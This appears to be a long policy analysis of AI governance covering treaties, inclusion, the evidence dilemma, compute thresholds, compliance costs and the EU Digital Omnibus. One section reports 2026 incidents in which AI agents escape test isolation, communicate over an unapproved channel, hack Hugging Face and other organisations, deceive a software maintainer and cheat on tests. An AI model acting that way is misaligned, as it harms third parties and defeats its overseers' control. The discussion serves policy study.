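If a country would gain nine times as much from secretly breaking a treaty as it would lose if caught, the other parties must be at least 90% likely to catch it in order to deter it. A military lead in AI could seem worth far more than any penalty a treaty might impose. The other parties would then need to detect hidden data centres almost perfectly, which intelligence agencies rarely promise to do.

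The scheme also depends on manufacturers adding features to their chips, and it monitors training compute, which is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. It would not detect a developer that tests its models carelessly or hides a model's escape. Detecting those failures requires people with access to the company, such as the independent experts whom the Australian committee wanted to place inside AI laboratories.

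This is a strong argument against starting with a treaty that caps what countries may build, but a weaker one against the less ambitious duties in the September call. A government gains little by failing to report an incident, and a victim in another country may well discover it anyway. Such rules can work even with imperfect checks, and inspectors would learn from applying them.

### Who gets a say

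Poorer countries have had little part in writing these agreements. A UN advisory body found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. The September statement was only somewhat broader. The list published in Finland included 20 countries, of which only Kenya and South Africa were from Africa and none were from Latin America.

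Officials who have never worked in Swahili are unlikely to prioritize tests in Swahili. Rules written without the countries they affect can also look like an attempt by rich states to keep powerful technology to themselves. Nuclear treaties have long faced that complaint, and it makes governments less willing to cooperate with inspectors.

The UN bodies are usually proposed as the way to include more countries, since every UN member can join the Global Dialogue. The Bridgetown proposal for shared computing power goes further, because a country with its own processors and trained staff can test AI models as well as discuss them. The participants called on governments, businesses and philanthropies to fund it, but none of them is obliged to.

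There is also a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much they can agree on. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that close allies can cooperate most deeply on AI, while larger groups have less common ground. The New Delhi declaration fits this pattern, and the Paris Call, with far fewer signatories, contains more specific promises.

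Kerry and colleagues use this to argue against any central institution. They prefer a loose network of summits, safety institutes, standards bodies and alliances, like the organisations that run the internet without a single authority. If one forum stalls, others can continue, and governments can see which experiments work. A central body would have to handle too many different problems and would struggle to keep up with the technology.

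The network has produced useful work since Kerry and colleagues wrote about it in February 2025, and its flexibility lets governments start new projects quickly. But having several forums helps only if at least one of them can do what is needed. When OpenAI took until September to tell Australia about a breach in June, none of the bodies in the network could have required it to report sooner. Kerry and colleagues also admit that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards, which is a worrying precedent for AI, whose failures may be harder to repair.

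### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, believes that serious coordination on AI will have to wait for a crisis. History offers some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments created the Financial Stability Board after a financial collapse. In both cases, governments had known about the danger beforehand but had not thought acting was worth the political difficulty. The escapes of summer 2026 can be read the same way. They were serious enough to produce the September call and the Paris Call, but not a binding agreement.

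The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample, because governments signed it before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But those governments had advantages that AI negotiators lack. No country thought its military power depended on making the banned chemicals, and manufacturers expected to develop substitutes for them.

Advocates of early rules also reply that countries may be unable to recover from the first crisis, for example if it is an engineered pandemic. Chatham House could be right about when governments will act, but they would be wise to act sooner if they can.

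Preparation matters even if the prediction is correct. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on what countries should report and how. Few had treated the guidelines as urgent, but negotiators turned much of them into binding law. Governments could prepare similarly for an AI crisis by agreeing now on what counts as a serious incident, whom to tell and how quickly, even if they decide later whether to make these rules binding.

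## Whether the dangers can be known in advance

Any list of dangers in a safety law is partly a forecast. European and Californian lawmakers wrote their lists before most of the harms on them had occurred, and people who would rather wait to regulate doubt that anyone can forecast well enough. Lawmakers also have to choose which models to cover, usually without knowing what those models can do.

### The evidence dilemma as an argument

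AI capabilities grow faster than evidence about their risks, which creates the evidence dilemma. Few people in the debate dispute this, but there is disagreement about whether acting too early or waiting too long is the more likely mistake, and which would do more harm.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote several arguments for delaying regulation and then respond to them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A chatbot that repeats what library books say about a pathogen, for example, adds very little. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor rejected estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because no past data can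 calibrate them. Insurers can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn down every year, but there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control. Seventeen academics, including Bommasani, took a milder position the same year. They wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal policy", but their position left room for lighter rules in the meantime.

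Testing does not always supply the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A sceptic can say that nobody had demonstrated a danger, but the companies thought the possibility was reason enough to act. The most direct way to find out would be to ask novices to build such a weapon, an experiment no one should run.

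Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Finally, AI companies employ or fund many of the people who produce the evidence.

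They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. This comparison is the weakest part of the paper, because a company can ask for more evidence out of self-interest and still be right that the evidence is thin. Not all of the 17 academics opposed regulation, either. One of them, Alondra Nelson, now advises California on stricter laws.

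Casper and colleagues' best argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, and process rules, which limit how the developer does it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of models, risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

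Reporting duties can be valuable even when a suspected danger is probably not real. Suppose that restricting a model would cost society $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the danger is real. The restriction is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10%. If lawmakers' best estimate is 5%, they should leave the model alone and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. But if a reporting duty showed them in time whether the danger was real, they could restrict the model only when necessary, and the expected cost would fall to $100 million. The information would be worth $900 million. If the reports revealed a real danger only one time in ten, and never raised a false alarm, they would still be worth $90 million.

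This calculation assumes that companies have something to report. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers often advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, a careful company may produce less evidence than a careless one. The calculation also assumes that the law requires the right information, which the events of 2026 put in doubt.

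### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had cut the models off from the internet and given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test, and no human had directed them to attack another company. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

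LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of which took part in the attack. Some of the others declined, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were.

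OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, spanning six of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

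Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. But it later concluded in its alignment assessment that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what a model said it believed.

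On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so this was not an escape.

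### What people predicted and what tests caught

Researchers and governments had predicted this kind of danger. Biden's 2023 order mentioned automated discovery of software flaws and evasion of human control, and the EU's Code and California's S.B. 53 cover cyberattacks and loss of control. Researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems sometimes find unintended ways to score well. A few months before the Hugging Face breach, the research nonprofit METR reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

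They were much worse at predicting how severe the behaviour would be and where it would appear. AISI had not expected actions of this "extent and severity". It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. Much of the public debate had concerned criminals misusing a released model, but these agents caused trouble during tests, before or apart from any public release.

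All of these incidents happened during safety testing, but none of the tests was designed to detect them. At AISI, general security monitoring raised the alarm. Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them" because it had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution.

When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the behaviour. The danger was therefore easy to measure once somebody had thought of the right test. Two newer Claude models behaved the same way about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply to the real world. By late September AISI had also developed a simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action of this kind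 more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The incidents give some support to people who favour waiting, since the damage was limited and researchers learned to measure the behaviour within about two months. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human. The evidence also emerged largely because Hugging Face noticed an attack and OpenAI then chose to explain it. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its records. The incidents also provide little evidence about biological weapons, for which a first failure could be far worse.

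### Whether a rule in force would have helped

No law in force in July clearly required the precautions that would have stopped these incidents. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's cases. California's S.B. 53 does not require live monitoring or a sealed test environment.

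California's law probably did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach either. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. They found that only the clause on deceptive models could apply, because the breach injured nobody, and that each of the clause's conditions was open to dispute. A developer must report an event only after deciding that it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but officials need the report to make that judgement themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's breakouts triggered California's law. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

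The EU's cybersecurity duty for the largest models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until after the Hugging Face breach, and the AI Act may not cover an internal model. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but LawAI points out that the company did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished products, and its reference to property damage seems to mean damage to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

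Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that S.B. 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the OpenAI incident. It seems plausible that the bill's reporting requirements would have applied, if the model was large enough. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the breach, because the shutdown switch it required is of little use to a company that does not know its agents are attacking anyone.

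Early rules can add to this kind of risk. The AI Act requires adversarial testing, and testers learn most from a model with its safeguards removed. A law that requires such tests should also require developers to contain them. OpenAI and Anthropic were running these tests anyway, so the law did not cause the incidents.

### Which dangers the laws list

According to CSIS, all the American frontier bills it studied cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. S.B. 53 was the first to add loss of control, and the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts followed. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation and calls for companies to consider threats to fundamental rights.

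The laws also differ in how much harm must be possible. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final text lowered to more than 50. California's S.B. 53 has an alternative threshold of $1 billion in losses per incident. If criminals used one model for 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near that threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, who found that S.B. 53 has no way to add up related incidents or to escalate a case when the harm would be permanent.

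A long list of dangers is safer when forecasts are poor, because a lawmaker who leaves out a danger may discover it only after an accident. But each addition makes more work for developers and may leave them less time for the worst risks. It makes sense to keep the list short for expensive precautions and much longer for incident reports. American states have mostly used narrow definitions for both.

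Outside the EU, few of the countries importing such regulation have tried to forecast what models might do. In Schwab and colleagues' sample of 20 jurisdictions, bans on uses of AI are nearly four times as common as bans on system capabilities. Bans on uses are easier to write, but they can usually be enforced only after someone has broken them.

### Three models against the thresholds

Lawmakers also have to predict which models will be dangerous. The EU's strictest duties normally start at 10^25 FLOP, while the full duties in California and New York start at 10^26 FLOP for developers with revenue above $500 million. Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill at an early stage, would use only spending thresholds. According to CSIS, it would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous 12 months.

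Three examples show how much the choice matters. The first is the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation. The second has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 40 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The third is a distilled model, meaning a small one trained partly on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

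To apply Michigan's test, assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations.

| | 400 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Distilled, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Approximate computing cost | $50 million | $330 million | $9 million |
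| EU's strictest duties | Yes | Yes | Only if designated |
| Full duties in California and New York | No | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Michigan's bill | Yes, if the developer's 12-month total exceeds $100 million | Yes | Yes, if the developer's 12-month total exceeds $100 million |

The distilled model is the hardest case, because it may have much of its teacher's ability. Suppose that the trillion-parameter model is the teacher and writes all 15 trillion tokens of the training text. This takes another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Under the AI Act's preamble, generating synthetic training data counts towards the total, so the small model would exceed the EU's threshold after all. But if the teacher writes only a tenth of the text, the total is 9.3 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Neither total includes the compute used to train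 the teacher. If the teacher belongs to a competitor, the small model's developer may not know enough to do the calculation.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because legislators were concerned about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They later removed the provision. CSIS thinks they realised that other techniques could also produce small but powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss.

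### Why fixed thresholds weaken

Training methods improve, so developers need less compute over time to reach the same ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations today will drop below a threshold T after

t = log(C / T) / log r

years. Suppose r is 3. A developer could then match the trillion-parameter model with less than 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, and with less than 10^25 in just under three years. A legislature that takes two years to amend a law would struggle to keep up. LawAI expects efficiency gains to produce models below 10^26 that are more capable than today's frontier.

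Outsiders also often don't know how much compute a developer used. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos, announced the month before, was not among the three. Public data also do not show whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had passed 10^26. A state that cannot inspect a company's records has to trust the figure the company reports.

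Casper and colleagues still defend compute thresholds for process rules. They argue that if the threshold is too low, a few companies have to do some unnecessary paperwork, and that knowing who is building large models is worth this small burden. The argument is convincing for harmless models that a law covers by mistake, but it does not address Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047 that a law might miss small, dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security.

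### Alternatives to counting compute

A capability test measures danger much more directly than a model's size does. A law could, for example, apply its strictest duties to any model that can find unknown software flaws without help, whatever its size. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then it may already be dangerous to its testers. Developers would have a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, and models that recognise a test may behave differently in it. The 2026 incidents also suggest that testers may not think of the right test.

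Selecting developers by size avoids these difficulties, because accountants can check revenue and spending. It can also cover models that a company uses only internally. LawAI recommends that companies that qualify as frontier developers in California report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. It would then no longer matter whether the model behind the Hugging Face breach was large enough to be covered.

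Revenue is a poor measure of a new company. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train a frontier model without counting as a large developer under California's law. The federal FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a large developer would need $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, so the same start-up would escape the heavier duties there too. Michigan's approach would cover the start-up, as well as a rich company's distilled models.

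Designation lets a regulator respond to a model that the rules' drafters did not anticipate. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, while an abandoned provision of S.B. 53 would only have let California's Attorney General propose such a change to the legislature. The European version is faster but gives officials more discretion, which companies may challenge. Both approaches require officials to know about the model first, so they work badly for secret internal models unless developers must register them.

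These methods work better together than alone. A legislature could use spending to decide who must register and report, since mistakes at that stage do little harm. It could then reserve expensive safeguards for models that show dangerous abilities, and use designation for cases that the tests miss. A small company with a dangerous distilled model might still escape notice, particularly if it publishes the weights before anyone has tested the model.

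### What evidence would settle the question

The best way to test whether dangers can be foreseen would be to record forecasts and check them later. Signatories to the EU's Code already have to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds their current risk tiers. The AI Office could compare those estimates with when the models appeared to learn whether companies can predict dangerous capabilities a year ahead or only a few weeks. Accurate forecasts would strengthen the case for substantive rules in advance, while forecasts that were usually wrong would give lawmakers more reason to rely on reporting and powers to respond quickly.

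Researchers also need to know whether tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory. They could rank models by how often each misbehaves in simulations such as AISI's, then check whether the models with the worst scores cause more incidents in use. They would need to count near misses as well as accidents, and to estimate how much people had used each model, because ten incidents in a thousand runs are much more worrying than ten in a billion.

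Regulators could judge the thresholds by recording the training compute of every model involved in a serious incident, even if they kept the figures confidential. If most incidents involved models below 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold would be too high. Regulators would also need the figures for models with no serious incidents, to see whether compute distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. California does not currently require incident reports to include training compute.

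## What early rules cost in innovation and adoption

The complaint that regulation kills innovation combines four different effects. Companies spend money on compliance, and they may release products later than they otherwise would. Investors may put their money elsewhere, so some firms never start. People and businesses may also be slower to use AI that would have helped them. Compliance spending can be traced through invoices, but the other three effects are things that did not happen, so researchers have to estimate them by comparing places or industries with and without the rules.

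Good comparisons are scarce because the laws are new. California's S.B. 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act both took effect in January 2026, and South Korea has not started imposing fines. Most of the research therefore concerns the EU's AI Act, and much of it measures reactions to the April 2021 proposal, years before companies had to comply with any of the rules.

### Compliance spending

The European Commission conceded in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that there are "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of it did not yet apply. In 2021, the Commission had forecast a theoretical maximum of around €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures. Some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Also in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, predicted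 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions about how many systems the rules cover and how much testing and paperwork firms would do anyway. A bank that already documents its credit models has little to add compared with a three-person company that may have no documentation.

Since February 2025, companies have had to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it. By that autumn, this duty had applied long enough for them to report what they spent on it. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to comply with the Act early, and 44 replied. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000. Nearly half the respondents had more than 750 employees, so a typical firm probably spends much less.

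Compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's, even when the small company spends far less. Suppose S.B. 53 costs a large developer $5 million a year for specialist staff and outside assessors. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the point at which the law's heaviest duties begin. A start-up with revenue of $2 million that had to spend $200,000, perhaps on one compliance officer and a lawyer, would spend 10% of its revenue.

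A rule's total cost also depends on how many companies it covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are subject to the heavier duties under S.B. 53. If each spent $5 million a year, the total would be $25 million to $40 million a year. California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply to ordinary businesses that use decision-making software. An estimate quoted in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* puts the cost of those rules at $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that.

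Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, criticized an even broader proposal, A.B. 1018, which would have regulated automated systems that make consequential decisions. He estimated that it could cost a firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. That estimate deserves little weight because he got it by asking four large language models, which have no access to companies' actual spending. His objection to the bill's definitions is stronger, since California's own water board had warned that the bill might cover Excel workbooks.

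Exempting small firms may lead companies to avoid growing past the threshold. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found this in France, where certain labour rules begin at 50 employees and unusually many firms had 49. The risk is small with S.B. 53, since few companies would turn away customers to save 1% of revenue. It would be larger under a law with a low threshold and expensive requirements.

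South Korea's AI law assigns high-impact duties according to how an AI system is used, so small firms can face them too. When the country's Startup Alliance surveyed about 100 AI start-ups in December 2025, a month before the law took effect, 98% had no working compliance system. Most of their compliance costs had therefore not yet begun.

### Delayed releases

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about half a year after American ones. Meta withheld a model that could interpret images from the EU. These cases arose from disputes over data protection and competition law, although critics of the AI Act often mention them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

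Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% said they had made no such changes. The developers have reason to dislike the rules, which may have biased their answers, and the mention of data handling suggests that some of them meant the EU's privacy law. Still, the survey suggests that regulation may lead some companies to release worse products rather than delay them.

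A delay can cost society much more than the paperwork does, depending on how much better the new product is than the one people already have. If a new model would save a million European workers two hours a week, and each hour is worth €30, a ten-week delay would cost €600 million if they had no earlier model. If they had one that already saved them 1.8 hours a week, the delay would cost only €60 million. The harm is therefore probably modest for the latest version of a chatbot and large for the first tool that detects a particular cancer.

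The EU's rules for models create less delay than their length suggests. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice needs no prior approval, can release a model with an interim report, and can run most of the required tests while preparing the launch. China's filing system delays releases directly, and filing took about two months in Beijing.

### Lost investment and new firms

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses patent applications to try to measure the AI Act's effect on innovation. Among 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, the study identified about 102,000 in core AI fields such as neural networks. It compared the yearly average for 2016 to 2020 with the figure for 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. AI applications from the EU rose by 98%, compared with 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world.

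These patent figures are decent evidence that the proposal did not cause an immediate collapse, but they cannot support much more. The study covers only one year after the proposal, and companies had already done much of the research behind that year's patents. AI patenting was also growing fast everywhere, so any later year would look high compared with a five-year average. In a more careful test, the researchers compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The real EU came out 3.8 percentage points ahead, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). The EU was also subsidising technology in these years, for example through its €43 billion Chips Act, and the method cannot separate the effects of the subsidies from those of the regulation.

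Tomić and Dragičević also asked why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States does. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they attributed about 2% of the gap to strict regulation, though the margin of error includes zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each explained far more. This result gives politicians little reason to expect deregulation to close the gap. But the study measured strictness with a general OECD index of product market regulation, which is of little use for judging AI safety rules, and the data end before any part of the AI Act applied.

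By contrast, Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups show that the formation of new firms in the EU fell relative to the United States after April 2021. Both findings could be true, since large companies file many of the patents and can cope with legal uncertainty better than a founder looking for a first investor. However, the start-up data run only to 2023, and Europe's relative decline may partly reflect the California-centred boom that followed ChatGPT.

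Investors seem to have expected the Act to help some companies at the expense of others. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, examines share prices around the April 2021 announcement. Firms that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than other firms, especially in high-risk AI. The paper's explanation is that experience with European regulators makes compliance easier. This fits the old complaint that regulation protects incumbents. The sample excludes start-ups because they have no share price.

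### Lessons from data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has a longer record than AI safety rules. It is only an analogy, because the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the strictest duties on AI models apply to a handful of developers.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares venture capital deals in data-heavy industries with deals in other industries, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. The deals date from 2014 to 2019. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to all European firms or all data-heavy ones. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. This figure leaves out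 rounds that European investors joined, so it does not measure the change in total investment. American investors also led fewer rounds. A lead investor usually vets the company and organises the deal, so the start-ups may have lost advice as well as money.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the apps that left may have been abandoned or careless with data, so their removal was partly what the regulation intended. The fall in new entry is harder to excuse, because nobody could know in advance which of the missing apps would have become popular.

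The same law looks better in patent data. Tomić and Dragičević found that privacy patents grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States after 2018. But inventions with applicants or inventors from several countries, a common sign of quality, grew faster in the EU, by 71% against 44%. The regulation may have discouraged many small experiments while encouraging a smaller number of serious ones.

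The GDPR evidence is a strong argument against broad AI duties that reach small firms, but a weak one against laws such as S.B. 53. A solo app developer had to comply with the GDPR but has no duties under S.B. 53 when building on someone else's frontier model.

### Italy's block and slower use

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The accounting researchers Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI lagged by about 8.7% during the block, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Mirova's summary of their paper.

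That is a surprisingly large effect for the loss of one chatbot for a month, when few companies had built it into their work. Investors probably also feared that Italy would restrict other AI tools. Direct evidence on output suggests a smaller loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose.

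A sudden ban is much harsher than a duty to test a model or publish a safety framework, so neither figure predicts the effects of such duties. Italy's block is more relevant to emergency powers like the shutdown orders proposed in California. By 2026 many more businesses depended on AI, so shutting down a leading model would probably do more damage than the block did.

### Whether rules build trust

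Supporters of early rules argue that people will use AI more if they trust it, so safety law can speed adoption. The Tony Blair Institute says that stable regulation attracts investment, citing studies of countries with strong contract enforcement. But contract enforcement helps nearly every business, so those studies are poor evidence about the effects of auditing AI models. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can increase public trust, and cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Many respondents could clearly have used reassurance, but the survey does not show whether a law would provide it.

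International data make the link look weaker. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, yet 66% used it regularly, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. Both trust and use were higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, although rich countries have generally gone further in regulating AI.

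Data on business use of AI in Europe don't clearly support either the claim that regulation slows adoption or the claim that it speeds adoption by building trust. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% did in 2025, the year the AI Act's first duties applied. The Act did not stop adoption, but better and cheaper models could explain the increase even if trust played no part. In 2025 the share ranged from about 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania, under the same Act, so skills, company size and digital infrastructure probably matter more than the regulation.

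Trust may still matter where a mistake could do serious harm and the customer cannot judge the product. A person can try a chatbot and stop if it is useless, but a hospital cannot safely learn by trial and error whether a diagnostic system misses tumours. Rules seem most likely to help adoption in cases like the hospital's. A serious accident could also quickly turn people against AI, and surveys taken beforehand cannot measure the benefit of preventing that.

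### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is the clearest example of a government giving up some early protection for competitiveness. On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the AI Act's main rules on high-risk uses were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them. The proposal was part of a wider campaign to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, before the end of 2029 (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow*, 2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the thinking to a 2024 report on competitiveness in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed excessive regulation for holding European companies back.

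Another reason was practical, because the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to prove compliance. Many member states were also late in appointing enforcement authorities. In the Commission's survey, 75% of respondents complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and just over half cited the late standards. Businesses and campaigners both told the Commission they did not want a major overhaul of the Act.

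The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case they never came. Legislators preferred certainty. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, they replaced this mechanism with fixed delays. The main changes are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
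|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
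| AI that makes realistic intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

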